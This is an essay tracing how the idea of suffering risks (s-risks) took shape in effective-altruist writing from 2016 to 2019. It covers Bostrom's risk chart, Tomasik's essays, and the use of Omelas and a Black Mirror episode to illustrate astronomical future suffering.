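# Torment fiction and the introduction of suffering risks (s-risks), 2016 to 2019

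## What is an s-risk, and who brought the term into use?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale. The usual examples are set in the distant future, such as a civilisation that spreads wild animals and their suffering through space, or computers that run enormous numbers of conscious programs, many of them in pain. The idea grew out of the discussion of existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future. It became established in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set it out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which later writers still cite for the definition.

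People who hear "suffering risk" today may think first of torment fiction, stories about a mind kept suffering without escape. The best known is probably Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a computer tortures the last humans out of hatred. The concept itself has drier origins, including a chart.

### Bostrom's chart of risks

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002), a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, which can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. This gives six categories. For example, a life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, a genocide that annihilates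 a people is local and terminal, and moderate global warming is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that definition includes futures in which humanity survives, such as one of permanent and oppressive stagnation. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) remarked that most discussion until then had dealt only with extinction, and he redrew the chart with finer categories. Scope now ran from one person to all or almost all future generations (pan-generational), and severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk had to be at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

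The words "at least" allow for risks beyond the edge of the chart. In a note, Bostrom wrote that the scope axis could extend to "cosmic", for a catastrophe that destroyed the capacity of our whole reachable part of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. He wrote that the severity axis could extend to "hellish", because some theories of value hold that certain states, such as having a horrible incurable disease, are much worse than death. He then set both possibilities aside.

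Max Daniel discussed such risks four years later in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, published in written form as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He defined s-risks as having the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity, which puts them at the far end of both axes. To illustrate severity, he said that a fatal car crash and lifelong torture have the same personal scope, but the torture is arguably worse. His real-life example of a life worse than none was that of a chicken in a battery cage, and he summed up s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but with an even larger scope. So a future can qualify without a torturer or any refined cruelty if it contains enough lives like a battery hen's.

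### Tomasik's essay and the article of 2016

Six years before that talk, Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, had started on the same worry from the side of space travel. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, asked whether suffering would rise or fall if humans or their successors colonised space. He began the essay in December 2011, made large additions in 2012 and 2013, and was still revising it in July 2019, so the present text is a poor guide to what he thought in the first month. Its main scenarios are these:

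- Colonists carry wild animals to other planets, where most of them die painfully soon after birth, as they do on Earth.
- A civilisation with vast computing power simulates evolution, warfare or possible minds in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain.
- An advanced AI relies on huge numbers of useful component programs that resemble the pain circuits of our own brains closely enough to suffer.
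- Something happens that nobody has thought of.

Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces. He counted only suffering, not happiness, and offered the number as a personal estimate that wasn't based on a model.

Tomasik used arithmetic to assess one objection, that if humans stay at home, crueller aliens may colonise the same region. Suppose colonisation under human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by a random alien civilisation causes 1. If P is the probability that aliens would come in our place, human colonisation causes less expected suffering whenever P is above 0.5. But human values might lose control of the project, to competition or to a rogue AI. If the probability of that is one half, and the result is as bad as alien colonisation, the expected harm from Earth becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5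 × 0.5 = 0.75, and P has to exceed 0.75. Tomasik doubted that anyone could be so confident about aliens, given that we have seen none. He knew the inputs were guesses and said that other values could reverse the result. He wanted people who care about suffering to bargain with supporters of space colonisation rather than try to stop it, accepting expansion if their concerns about suffering were taken seriously.

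Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik in a footnote as the person who "essentially coined the term". "Essentially" is fair, since his title has the words "risks", "astronomical" and "suffering", and the shorter forms that spread, "suffering risks" and "s-risks", appear together in the summary of Althaus and Gloor's article.

The same footnote mentions that Bostrom had used the phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe". *Hellish existential catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruists' discussion site, the EA Forum, gives it as another name for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the term to any artificial general intelligence whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe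 with paperclips. Yudkowsky wanted designers to keep well away from any design that could end in a fate worse than death. Both versions compare the bad future with extinction. Althaus and Gloor's definition of s-risk does not require that comparison, and their own example would not qualify if it did.

### The organisations

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), for which Daniel spoke in Boston, later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala recalled that FRI had approached him because of his writings on these topics. He described it as the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, in the German-speaking countries, and quoted its tagline, "We explain how humanity can best reduce suffering."

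Daniel still wrote on behalf of FRI in a passage he revised in June 2019, so the organisation changed its name after that month. It has since put the new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), into older documents, and its site lists Tomasik's essay, dated 2013, as a CLR publication. "CLR" in a text from 2016 therefore refers to FRI.

In 2017, Daniel knew of no effective altruist organisation other than FRI with an explicit focus on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor said the same in the version of their article last edited in August 2019, though they credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with real contributions. The encyclopedia entry on s-risks at LessWrong, a community site where much of the discussion takes place, now lists two organisations, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering. If Althaus and Gloor kept their statement up to date,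 the Center for Reducing Suffering began working on s-risks after August 2019.

### How the definition changed

Althaus and Gloor now define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". They use "significant" to mean significant relative to the expected future suffering that someone's actions could still affect.

The definition of s-risks in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering* was almost certainly worded differently in 2016. Early readers quoted the article as defining them by an astronomical amount of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel's 2017 definition puts "severe suffering on a cosmic scale" before the same phrase, which the LessWrong entry still uses. A catalogue copy of the article's abstract, listed under Althaus and Gloor (2019), has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the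 article on CLR's site has the "cosmically significant" phrase. Sotala and Gloor also wrote of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale" in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

The definition was probably revised in the summer of 2019. Daniel's page lists changes in June of that year and now opens with the new definition, though the body of the talk still has the old one. Althaus and Gloor's article lists its last edit in August but keeps its original publication date, so *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni's later introduction on CLR's site, quotes the new wording as "Althaus and Gloor 2016".

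The older definition counts a future event as an s-risk if its suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's past. In a large enough future, almost any misfortune meets this standard, because even a tiny unhappy minority could outnumber everyone who has ever lived. The newer definition counts an event only if it would make a real difference to the total future suffering that people can expect and could influence. This is more useful for deciding what to work on but harder to apply, because nobody has a good estimate of that total.

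Althaus and Gloor illustrate the difference between s-risks and existential risks with an event that would create 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity's potential would remain almost wholly intact. The event would therefore not be an existential risk, except in the weak sense, which they concede, that the future would be slightly better if those beings were happy too. It would still be an s-risk because 10^25 is an enormous number, a billion times Bostrom's conservative estimate of the 10^16 human lives that Earth alone could still support.

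The example easily meets the older definition, at least if one counts only human suffering. Including animals makes the comparison less clear, since they account for some of Earth's past suffering. It is also less clear that the example meets the newer definition. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future with 10^35 unhappy beings. Expected suffering is then at least 10^33 unhappy lives, and 10^25 is one hundred-millionth of that, which is hard to call significant. The example meets the newer definition only for people who expect far less suffering.

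The relation between s-risks and existential risks was never quite settled either. Daniel presented s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. In the passage revised in 2019, he allowed an exception for a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether such a universe falls short of humanity's potential depends on whether the happiness can make up for the suffering. The LessWrong entry follows Daniel's earlier view and describes all s-risks as arguably hyperexistential. By the definitions above, that cannot be right for Althaus and Gloor's 10^25 scenario, because someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering at anything like equal rates would much prefer that future to a lifeless universe filled with paperclips.

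### Suffering-focused ethics

These disputes about definition reflect a moral disagreement. FRI was openly committed to suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement with other views as an exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes, by your values, to make up for a given amount of suffering. Work to prevent extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future, so they reason that it is good only if you expect the ratio of happiness to suffering in that future to exceed your exchange rate.

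Suppose someone expects the future to contain a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If they think ten units of happiness compensate for one of suffering, preventing extinction looks excellent. If they think it takes a thousand, preventing extinction looks harmful on balance, and it makes more sense to improve the future's quality. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio at 1,000,000 to 1, which would favor preventing extinction at nearly any exchange rate. Althaus and Gloor thought this figure was far too high, because nobody knows enough about the far future to defend it. They accepted that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering when both count equally, plausibly by a good margin. But they noted that most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so the median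 future is less likely to be positive.

People without a suffering-focused view can also want fewer s-risks, since almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things equal. Those who hold the view give s-risks higher priority, so Althaus and Gloor spent part of their article urging them to cooperate with people whose main concern is extinction.

### Minds that could suffer

Many of the scenarios also assume artificial sentience, meaning that a computer program or other artefact could have experiences, including painful ones. Daniel noted that not all philosophers accept this, but that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind imply it is possible in principle. An upload, or brain emulation, is the special case of a human mind copied into a computer and run there. Wild animals on terraformed planets would suffer even if artificial sentience were impossible, but Tomasik expected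 digital minds to matter far more, since computers around a star could use much more of its energy than life on a planet's surface does.

A suffering subroutine is a component program that suffers while it does useful work for a larger system. Daniel compared its pain to the pain that teaches a person not to touch a hot plate. Mind crime is Bostrom's term for harm to conscious minds that an AI creates inside its own computations, for instance when it simulates people in detail to predict their behavior and the simulated people can feel. The AI does not want anyone to suffer in either case. Althaus and Gloor do mention deliberate harm, but as a means of extortion, where one side in a conflict might threaten to create suffering to get something from a more compassionate opponent.

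They also consider the objection that an indifferent AI might just as easily create happy subroutines by accident. They answer that human ideas of the good are complicated and easy to miss, while agony alone is enough to make a state bad. Few people, they suggest, would care much whether a mind that existed for a few seconds was blissful, but many more would care if it was in agony. That seems right as a description of common intuitions, but it does not establish how often an indifferent process would produce either kind of mind.

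## Which stories did the early s-risk writers use?

Between 2016 and 2019, there were only a handful of introductory texts on s-risks. Tomasik had already written two essays that laid the groundwork. One set out the main scenarios for future suffering, and *Omelas and Space Colonization* compared a colonised galaxy with the city in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin. In September 2016, Althaus and Gloor published their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, then called FRI.

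Four more texts followed in 2017. Daniel's *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* explained the concept to newcomers in Boston. Tobias Baumann posted a general introduction on his own s-risk website in August (Baumann, 2017), and his *S-risk FAQ* answered common questions a month later (Baumann, 2017). In December, the journal *Informatica* published Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Lucas Perry interviewed Sotala about that paper in June 2018 for the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

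These are the stories in each text, with the real cases that the writers put beside them:

| Text | Fiction | Space it gets | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, essay on future suffering (2011, revised to 2019) | No story; one video game, *Total War: Rome II* | A passing comparison | Wild animals, farm animals |
| Tomasik, essay on Omelas (probably early 2010s, revised later) | Omelas; Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" | The main argument | A girl buried alive, pigs buried alive, wild animals |
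| Althaus and Gloor (2016) | Omelas | Seven words in brackets | Factory farming, wild animals |
| Daniel, talk (2017) | A *Black Mirror* story | The opening illustration | Factory farming |
| Baumann, introduction (2017) | None | None | Factory farming, industrial war |
| Baumann, FAQ (2017) | Sends newcomers to Daniel's talk | One sentence | First example is hypothetical: simulations that can feel |
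| Sotala and Gloor (2017) | Omelas and six other works | A clause, a parenthesis and three footnotes | Slave trade, factory farming, gladiators, the Aum Shinrikyo cult |
| Sotala, interview with the Future of Life Institute (2018) | None | None | Holocaust, slave trade, factory farming, evolution |

At least four of the eight texts name a story of torment. Omelas appears most often, in three texts, all by Tomasik or Gloor. Tomasik's Omelas essay thanks Adriano Mannino for inspiring part of it, and Mannino co-wrote *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) with Gloor, so mentioning Omelas may have been a habit among a few friends and colleagues. Or Gloor may have found the story on his own, since it is a standard example in moral philosophy.

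Sotala and Gloor mention by far the most fiction, with seven works in twelve pages. Besides Omelas, they discuss the television series *Westworld*, in which visitors to a theme park abuse humanlike robots. One footnote lists Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", D. Ryding's story "Yes, Jolonah, There Is A Hell", and the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas". Another mentions Mary Gentle's "Human Waste". A third gives Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" as an example of a flawed utopia, which they say does not seem to contain enormous suffering. Five of the seven works are in their list of 75 references.

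Five of the seven stories also appear in a single section of the paper, about people who use better technology to be cruel on purpose. Its scenarios include a society that keeps criminals alive to torture them forever, and slave owners who can heal their slaves after every injury. Sotala and Gloor name no stories when they discuss suffering subroutines and mind crime, where an AI causes suffering without having it as a goal. In the interview about the paper six months later, neither Sotala nor Perry mentioned any fiction.

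A story missing from these texts may still have been told elsewhere. The catalogue in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, and any of the early ones could contain a story. Much of the discussion also took place in private or left no trace. Althaus and Gloor cite estimates from personal communication with effective altruists, and Sotala told Perry's listeners that he posted a lot of material on his personal Facebook page. Someone may well have compared s-risks to Ellison's torturing computer in a thread there, or in an unrecorded talk.

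The surviving texts have changed too. Baumann's introduction now links to articles he wrote later. His FAQ on the Center for Reducing Suffering's site now has Althaus and Gloor's newer definition of s-risks, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) still quotes the older one, with its "astronomical scale", from the same article. This is further evidence that Althaus and Gloor changed their wording. It also means that someone edited Baumann's FAQ after 2017 and could also have added or removed stories.

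### Factory farms, slave ships and wars

Farm animals come up in at least seven of the eight texts, more than any story does. Baumann relied on them most. In his introduction, he argued that industrialisation multiplied the number of animals that people raise and kill, often in deplorable conditions, though hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. People wanted cheap, tasty food, and factory farms were a feasible way to produce it. He concluded that "technological capacity plus indifference" is enough to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

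He then applied this to artificial minds. They might be economically useful, which would give people a reason to create them in large numbers. They might also be so unlike us that we would find it hard to empathise with them, or fail to notice that they could feel anything. He noted that for thousands of years philosophers and scientists failed to recognise that animals could feel. The same conditions, large numbers of useful minds and little concern for them, produced factory farms.

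Baumann called this an incidental s-risk, in which an efficient solution to some problem happens to involve a lot of suffering. He contrasted it with an agential s-risk, in which someone wants to do harm, out of sadism or as part of a conflict. The distinction helps explain the pattern in Sotala and Gloor's paper. Most torment fiction has a torturer, so it illustrates agential s-risks well, while factory farming illustrates incidental ones. Omelas fits neither category neatly, because the citizens don't enjoy the child's misery but do knowingly depend on it.

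Factory farming also did a job in Baumann's argument that a story could not have done. He wanted to show that the probability of s-risks was not negligible, and he gave three reasons:

- S-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one happens may be considerable even if each is unlikely.
- The assumptions behind them are plausible, for example that technological progress will continue and that powerful people may not care enough about weaker beings.
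- There are precedents, factory farming above all, which he described as structurally similar to incidental s-risks but smaller in scale.

A precedent rules out the view that decent people would never let such a thing happen. It is weak evidence of how often such things happen, because Baumann chose this one for how bad it was. He acknowledged the argument that human expansion has reduced suffering overall by destroying the habitats of wild animals, but replied that this effect was purely incidental and that we could learn little from it about future technology. He also expected that cultured meat, grown from cells, could make animal farming obsolete.

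Sotala and Gloor discuss a stronger version of that last point, from a 2017 EA Forum essay by Ben West. West argued that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and cause suffering when it is the easiest way to get what they want. If cultured meat becomes cheaper than factory farming, the same laziness will end factory farming, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. So the analogy can support optimism as well as pessimism. Which is right depends on whether the most efficient technology of the far future involves minds that suffer, and nobody knows that yet. West conceded that the desire for efficiency could still lead to massive suffering, for instance in simulated game worlds whose characters can feel.

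Sotala and Gloor took other cases from the history of technology. Advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. About 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. These examples support the modest claim that better technology doesn't automatically lead to better lives. In the interview, Sotala went a little further, saying that history shows no consistent global trend towards less suffering. He called it a reasonable assumption, though not the only possible one, that technology would keep enabling more suffering.

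Sotala also used the Holocaust there to explain why people should care about s-risks. Most people think something so terrible must never happen again. He suggested that such events might happen repeatedly if humanity spreads through space and nothing else changes. His argument doesn't depend on fiction or artificial minds.

War gets relatively little attention. Baumann mentioned that industrial technology brought chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and total war, but added in a note that, according to Steven Pinker, military casualties per head have fallen over time. As examples of cruelty, Sotala and Gloor used the Roman gladiator fights and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tortured its own members and defectors. They also cited opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth in Victorian London, who worried that it might cause improper dreams. They were concerned that an AI that learned its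 values from human history might adopt similar ones and rank them above the relief of pain.

Some of these writers thought their subject was too dry to move people. Baumann said it was no surprise that few people worked on s-risks, because abstract considerations about the far future don't "pull on our emotional heartstrings". Althaus and Gloor similarly wrote that s-risks often involve unusual or small minds, for which people feel less empathy. A vivid story would have been an obvious remedy, but Baumann's introduction has none, and Althaus and Gloor's article has only its few words on Omelas.

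### Omelas and the colonised galaxy

In Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the people of a beautiful city can live in joy only if a single child suffers alone in a dark room. The child is naked and starving, eats half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, and sits in its own excrement, covered in sores. Everyone in Omelas knows about the child and understands that their happiness, their friendships, the health of their children and even their good weather depend on its misery. Most stay, but a few, the people in the title, leave the city and do not come back.

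Tomasik considered three ways to read the story:

- Many readers find the arrangement abhorrent at first but later decide that it isn't so bad. They reason that to care so much about one child is to ignore the scale of the joy in the rest of the city. This was Tomasik's own reaction when he read the story in 2006.
- Other readers object to the unfairness. It is wrong for one child to suffer for everybody else, but it would be fair if everybody suffered a little for their own greater joy.
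- A negative utilitarian, who thinks that reducing suffering matters far more than creating happiness or is all that matters, may say that no amount of paradise can outweigh one person's abject misery.

Tomasik mentioned a warning from the philosopher Toby Ord not to confuse the negative utilitarian's intuition with the egalitarian's. Tomasik himself leaned towards negative utilitarianism and did not regard equality as important. So his views had changed a good deal since 2006, and they kept changing. From 2013 he thought that happiness had no intrinsic value, and as of 2022 he thought it had "a tiny bit".

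Tomasik addressed his argument to people who work to prevent human extinction. Many of them hope that our descendants will fill the reachable universe with happy lives. But more computing power also brings more capacity to create suffering, and Tomasik thought people could never make the worst futures unlikely enough, though they could make them less likely. In his view, a colonised galaxy would therefore be a kind of Omelas, and anyone who helps humanity to spread helps to secure its future. People who find Omelas repugnant, for whatever reason, may wish to reconsider that work.

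He quoted Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" to show what the optimists hope for. It is an imaginary letter to people alive today from someone who lives in a wonderful future. "Every second is so good that it would blow our minds," the letter writer says, if their capacity had not already increased. He begs the present generation to help bring his world into existence. Like Le Guin's story, the letter uses one individual to stand for a vast number of lives.

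The two fictions support opposite priorities because of a disagreement about people who don't exist yet. The letter moves us only if its writer would lose something by never existing. Tomasik thought the writer would not, because nonexistence involves no suffering and is fine for everyone, whereas torture is horrifying for the person who undergoes it. On that view, creating the letter's writer isn't urgent, but sparing the child is very urgent. Someone who thinks a wonderful life is worth creating for its own sake will find both fictions compelling.

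### Is Omelas too kind a comparison?

Tomasik then claimed that the comparison was "too charitable" to space colonisation. In Omelas, one child suffers and everyone else is happy. He expected a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness in a post-human future, with a real chance of more suffering than happiness. On his view, even people who would accept Omelas should have doubts about the future they are working for.

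This claim needs only weak assumptions. If Omelas has 100,000 inhabitants, one person in 100,000 lives in misery. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future in which half of all people live as badly as the child, and everyone is happy otherwise. If the population is the same either way, the expected share of miserable lives is one in 200, which is 500 times the share in Omelas. The chance of the bad future would have to fall to one in 50,000 for the two shares to be equal.

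Tomasik's claim depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering, which optimists disputed. The effective altruists who told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering would think the galaxy much better than an Omelas of 100,000. But by the same arithmetic, they could defend that figure only if they put the chance of the half-miserable future at no more than two in a million, and few people could justify such confidence about anything in the distant future. The claim therefore looks right for anyone who adds up expected happiness and suffering, even if Tomasik is much too pessimistic about the most likely outcome.

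A reader might object that the child in Omelas certainly suffers, while the victims in space are only probable. Our descendants might eliminate all suffering, and if they failed, it would be by accident. Tomasik accepted that this was possible in theory, but answered that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either. They can't have their paradise without the child's suffering, just as the colonisers can't have theirs without some risk of massive suffering.

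This answers only part of the objection. It shows that good intentions don't distinguish the colonisers from the citizens, but a risk is still different from a certainty. People routinely accept small risks of terrible harm that they would never inflict on a particular person. For example, they drive, although some drivers and passengers will burn to death in crashes.

How much the difference matters depends on the kind of risk. If each mind faces its own small chance of a terrible life, large numbers make it nearly certain that some will have one. In a future with 10^35 minds, a chance of one in a billion billion for each would still produce about 10^17 terrible lives, and Tomasik's comparison would hold almost exactly. But if the risk is all or nothing, for example because a single AI fixes the values of the whole future, there may be no victims at all, so the colonisers would be gambling,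 unlike Le Guin's citizens.

Someone who follows the third reading strictly doesn't need to settle this. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one person's torture, then happiness can't justify any risk of torture. But that reasoning would rule out letting human history continue for the sake of future happiness, as well as space travel, because some people on Earth are already as badly off as the child. Tomasik was willing to think in that direction, and wrote that Buddhists who hoped to escape the cycle of rebirth had missed the simplest method, which is to create no new lives.

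### Where the analogy breaks down

The comparison has other weak points, and some of them strengthen Tomasik's argument. Freeing the child in Omelas would take something away from happy people who already exist, whereas the happy people of a colonised galaxy don't exist yet, and on many moral views it wouldn't wrong them never to be created. Sotala and Gloor include among their suffering-focused intuitions the view that making existing people happy matters more than making new happy people. Anyone who shares it has a stronger case against colonisation than against Omelas.

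A second difference favours the colonisers. The city's happiness depends on the child's misery and would end if someone comforted the child, whereas most of the suffering that Tomasik feared would be a by-product. Wild animals on a terraformed planet, for example, would suffer without making anyone happier. People who object to Omelas because the citizens use a child as a tool might therefore find a colonised galaxy less repugnant. Suffering subroutines are the exception and come closest to Le Guin's child, because their pain would be useful.

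More important in practice, the citizens of Omelas can accept the bargain or leave, but they can't improve it, and leaving doesn't help the child. People who worry about the future can try to improve it without giving up what is good in it. Tomasik recommended this in his longer essay, where he proposed bargaining with supporters of colonisation. He didn't think walking away would help. In the Omelas essay he guessed that about 90 per cent of people had no strong opinion on whether humanity ever builds artificial general intelligence, and that most of them would rather stop if they understood the danger to their grandchildren. But he saw no acceptable way to stop, because the only methods he could think of were the collapse of society or a world government that banned the technology.

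### The girl and the pigs

Tomasik then described a real victim, in a passage more harrowing than his account of Le Guin's story. Turkish police had found the body of a 16-year-old girl under a chicken pen. According to the police, her relatives had buried her alive for talking to boys, and there was soil in her lungs and stomach. Tomasik asked readers to imagine being the girl and described, breath by breath, what suffocating would be like. He argued that other people's enjoyment at other moments does not make up for such an experience.

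He expected readers to object that colonisers don't bury people alive. He answered that they would increase the number of minds so much that even many humane futures could contain astronomically more such events than Earth does today. He then asked why anyone who would not inflict severe suffering to bring happy people into existence should let natural and social forces do it for them.

Tomasik raised the same question using the case of 1.4 million pigs buried alive in South Korea in 2011. He asked whether we should use our resources to prevent such suffering or to create new happy lives as compensation, and then whether we would bury the pigs ourselves to create those lives. The two choices have the same outcome, as he held, but many people think causing a harm is morally different from failing to prevent one, so their horror at the second question doesn't settle how they should answer the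 first. The example is most persuasive to readers who already judge actions by their outcomes, as many effective altruists do.

Tomasik also drew on process theology, in which God has limited power and can only nudge the world towards better states. He observed that such a God doesn't walk away from Omelas, because he keeps urging creation forward in the belief that its goods justify its evils. Tomasik suggested that humanity is in a similar position towards the far future. He quoted the philosopher John Hick's doubt that the starving, or the victims of Auschwitz, could be expected to share that God's point of view. The same doubt applies to the colonisers' point of view, since the people who decide that the suffering is justified are unlikely to be the ones who suffer.

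### Omelas in the later texts

Althaus and Gloor mentioned the story only in passing. They compared work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures. A tiny share of the tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards, and the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. In between are the "better futures", which have vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and which they described in brackets as "somewhat analogous to the situation in Omelas". They didn't summarise the story or name Le Guin, so they evidently expected readers to know it.

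Omelas is one of the good outcomes in that lottery. This agrees with Tomasik's view that the story is too kind a picture of what to expect, and it means the story did not represent the outcome Althaus and Gloor feared most. It resembles their example of 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones, though the unhappy are a much smaller share of that future than of Le Guin's city. In the interview, Sotala described a similar future, with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. He thought some value systems would not rank it below extinction, but that it was probably worth avoiding under all of them.

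Sotala and Gloor cite Omelas as evidence that many people share the intuition that "torture-level suffering cannot be counterbalanced". They also cite the widespread belief that no number of minor pains adds up to something worse than an instant of torture, and they suggest that the intuition may contribute to absolute prohibitions on torture. Ord's warning applies here, because readers who recoil from Omelas may do so because the bargain is unfair to the child, and some of them might accept it if the citizens took turns in the room. Tomasik called the story a classic parable "in defense of egalitarian intuitions", so he would presumably agree that its popularity is weak evidence for the intuition Sotala and Gloor describe.

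## How did a Black Mirror episode come to introduce s-risks in 2017?

Althaus and Gloor could leave Omelas unexplained, but Daniel's audience in Boston was new to s-risks, and he began with *Black Mirror*, a British television series of self-contained stories, most of them about technology that makes life worse. The story he used comes from "White Christmas", a special written by Charlie Brooker that first aired in December 2014. Daniel never gave the episode's title, but the characters' names and the egg-shaped device identify it.

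He didn't say why he chose the episode either, though it suited his purpose. He had to explain what an upload is before he could explain why anyone would worry about a universe full of them. He could use the episode's character as an example of an upload with a face and a name, and show pictures from the episode on his slides.

### Greta's part in the talk

In Daniel's retelling, people can copy human minds into small computing devices. Matt's job is to persuade these uploads to serve as virtual butlers who run their owners' smart homes. An upload called Greta refuses. To break her will, Matt speeds up her experience of time so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

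The talk exists in two versions, a transcript on the EA Forum and a text on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site based on Daniel's notes. In the transcript, Daniel names the series, tells the story, and says he hopes his listeners agree that it would be undesirable. In the text based on his notes, he asks readers to imagine the story before saying that it comes from television and "did not really happen".

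In both versions, Daniel then says that no scenario we can imagine now is likely to happen in exactly that form. But he thinks many plausible scenarios are like Greta's in some ways, or worse, and he calls the risks of those scenarios s-risks. Taken literally, that would make Greta's confinement an s-risk. Readers of the written version are less likely to make this mistake, because a paragraph above the story defines the term. Listeners in Boston heard Greta's story first and got the definition only after Daniel had explained Bostrom's chart of scope and severity.

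He returns to Greta when he reaches the far corner of that chart. In the written version, he asks readers to imagine her ordeal on an enormously larger scale, for example because countless other uploads suffer it too. On stage, he asked the audience to imagine that she stays in solitary confinement for the rest of her life, and that the same happens to a large population of uploads across the universe. Making her confinement lifelong matters because he had illustrated extreme severity with lifelong torture, and in the episode her confinement ends. He also offered an alternative without uploads, something like factory farming repeated across the galaxy.

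Daniel didn't mention Greta again in the Boston talk. In the written version, he returns to her when he argues that s-risks don't require malice. He writes that Matt "wasn't evil in the sense that he intrinsically valued Greta's suffering" and only wanted her to obey her owner. He adds that the story "wasn't an s-risk", but says it illustrates the importance of artificial sentience and how an agent without evil intent can cause severe suffering.

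The transcript has neither passage, so Daniel's explicit correction reached only his readers. He may have skipped the passages on stage to save time, or added them when he prepared the text for publication.

The questions after the talk suggest that uploads had made an impression. Three of the five were about them, at least in part:

- One questioner wanted to know whether Daniel could describe any s-risks that didn't involve AI or uploaded brains. He answered that the most plausible ones do involve artificial sentience, partly because it would be easy to create artificial minds in large numbers. But he could also imagine a messier future, in which many factions control AI and one of them misuses some new technology for profit, with results closer to factory farming.
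- Another asked why anyone should care about an uploaded brain. Daniel described a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons with chips one at a time. Replacing the first neuron surely doesn't make you less sentient, and it is hard to say at which later step people should stop caring about you.
- A third asked why a superintelligence would run brains that suffer, when it could run brains that feel nothing either way. Daniel pointed out that programmers train many AI systems with signals about how well they are doing. He didn't claim that present algorithms suffer much, but he worried that later systems might keep this design and be more sentient.

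Daniel could easily have used Greta to answer the third question, because her suffering is what makes her work, but he didn't mention her. Perhaps he regarded her only as a way to introduce the subject.

### Accident, conflict and evil intent

Daniel expected some listeners to think that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that someone would have to aim for it. He agreed that people were very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering, or to intentionally create large numbers of suffering AIs. But he argued that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what we should worry about, because s-risks could also come about by accident or through conflict.

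He gave two examples of accidents. In the first, the earliest artificial minds can suffer but are "voiceless". They are more like animals than people and can't tell anyone about their pain, so their makers may create huge numbers of them without noticing it. The second is based on the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI might simulate minds that can feel, to learn more about paperclip production or to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens who would interfere. It might also create suffering subroutines to do its work.

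In a conflict, agents compete for the same resources and adopt strategies that leave the whole group worse off, even if all of them dislike suffering. On stage, Daniel used the example of war, which countries rarely want for the bloodshed itself but sometimes enter to further their strategic interests. In the written version, he also uses Matt and Greta, and cites war and factory farming as historical evidence that terrible suffering doesn't require sadism or hatred.

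War and factory farming are better evidence than Greta because they happened, and they show that malice isn't necessary. But whether evil intent is a tiny part of the problem depends on how much suffering each route would produce as well as how likely it is. Suppose malice is a hundred times less likely than accident to cause an s-risk but would produce a thousand times as much suffering, because a malicious agent would design minds for agony while a paperclip maximiser would create only as much pain as its work required. Malice would then account for ten times as much expected suffering as accident.

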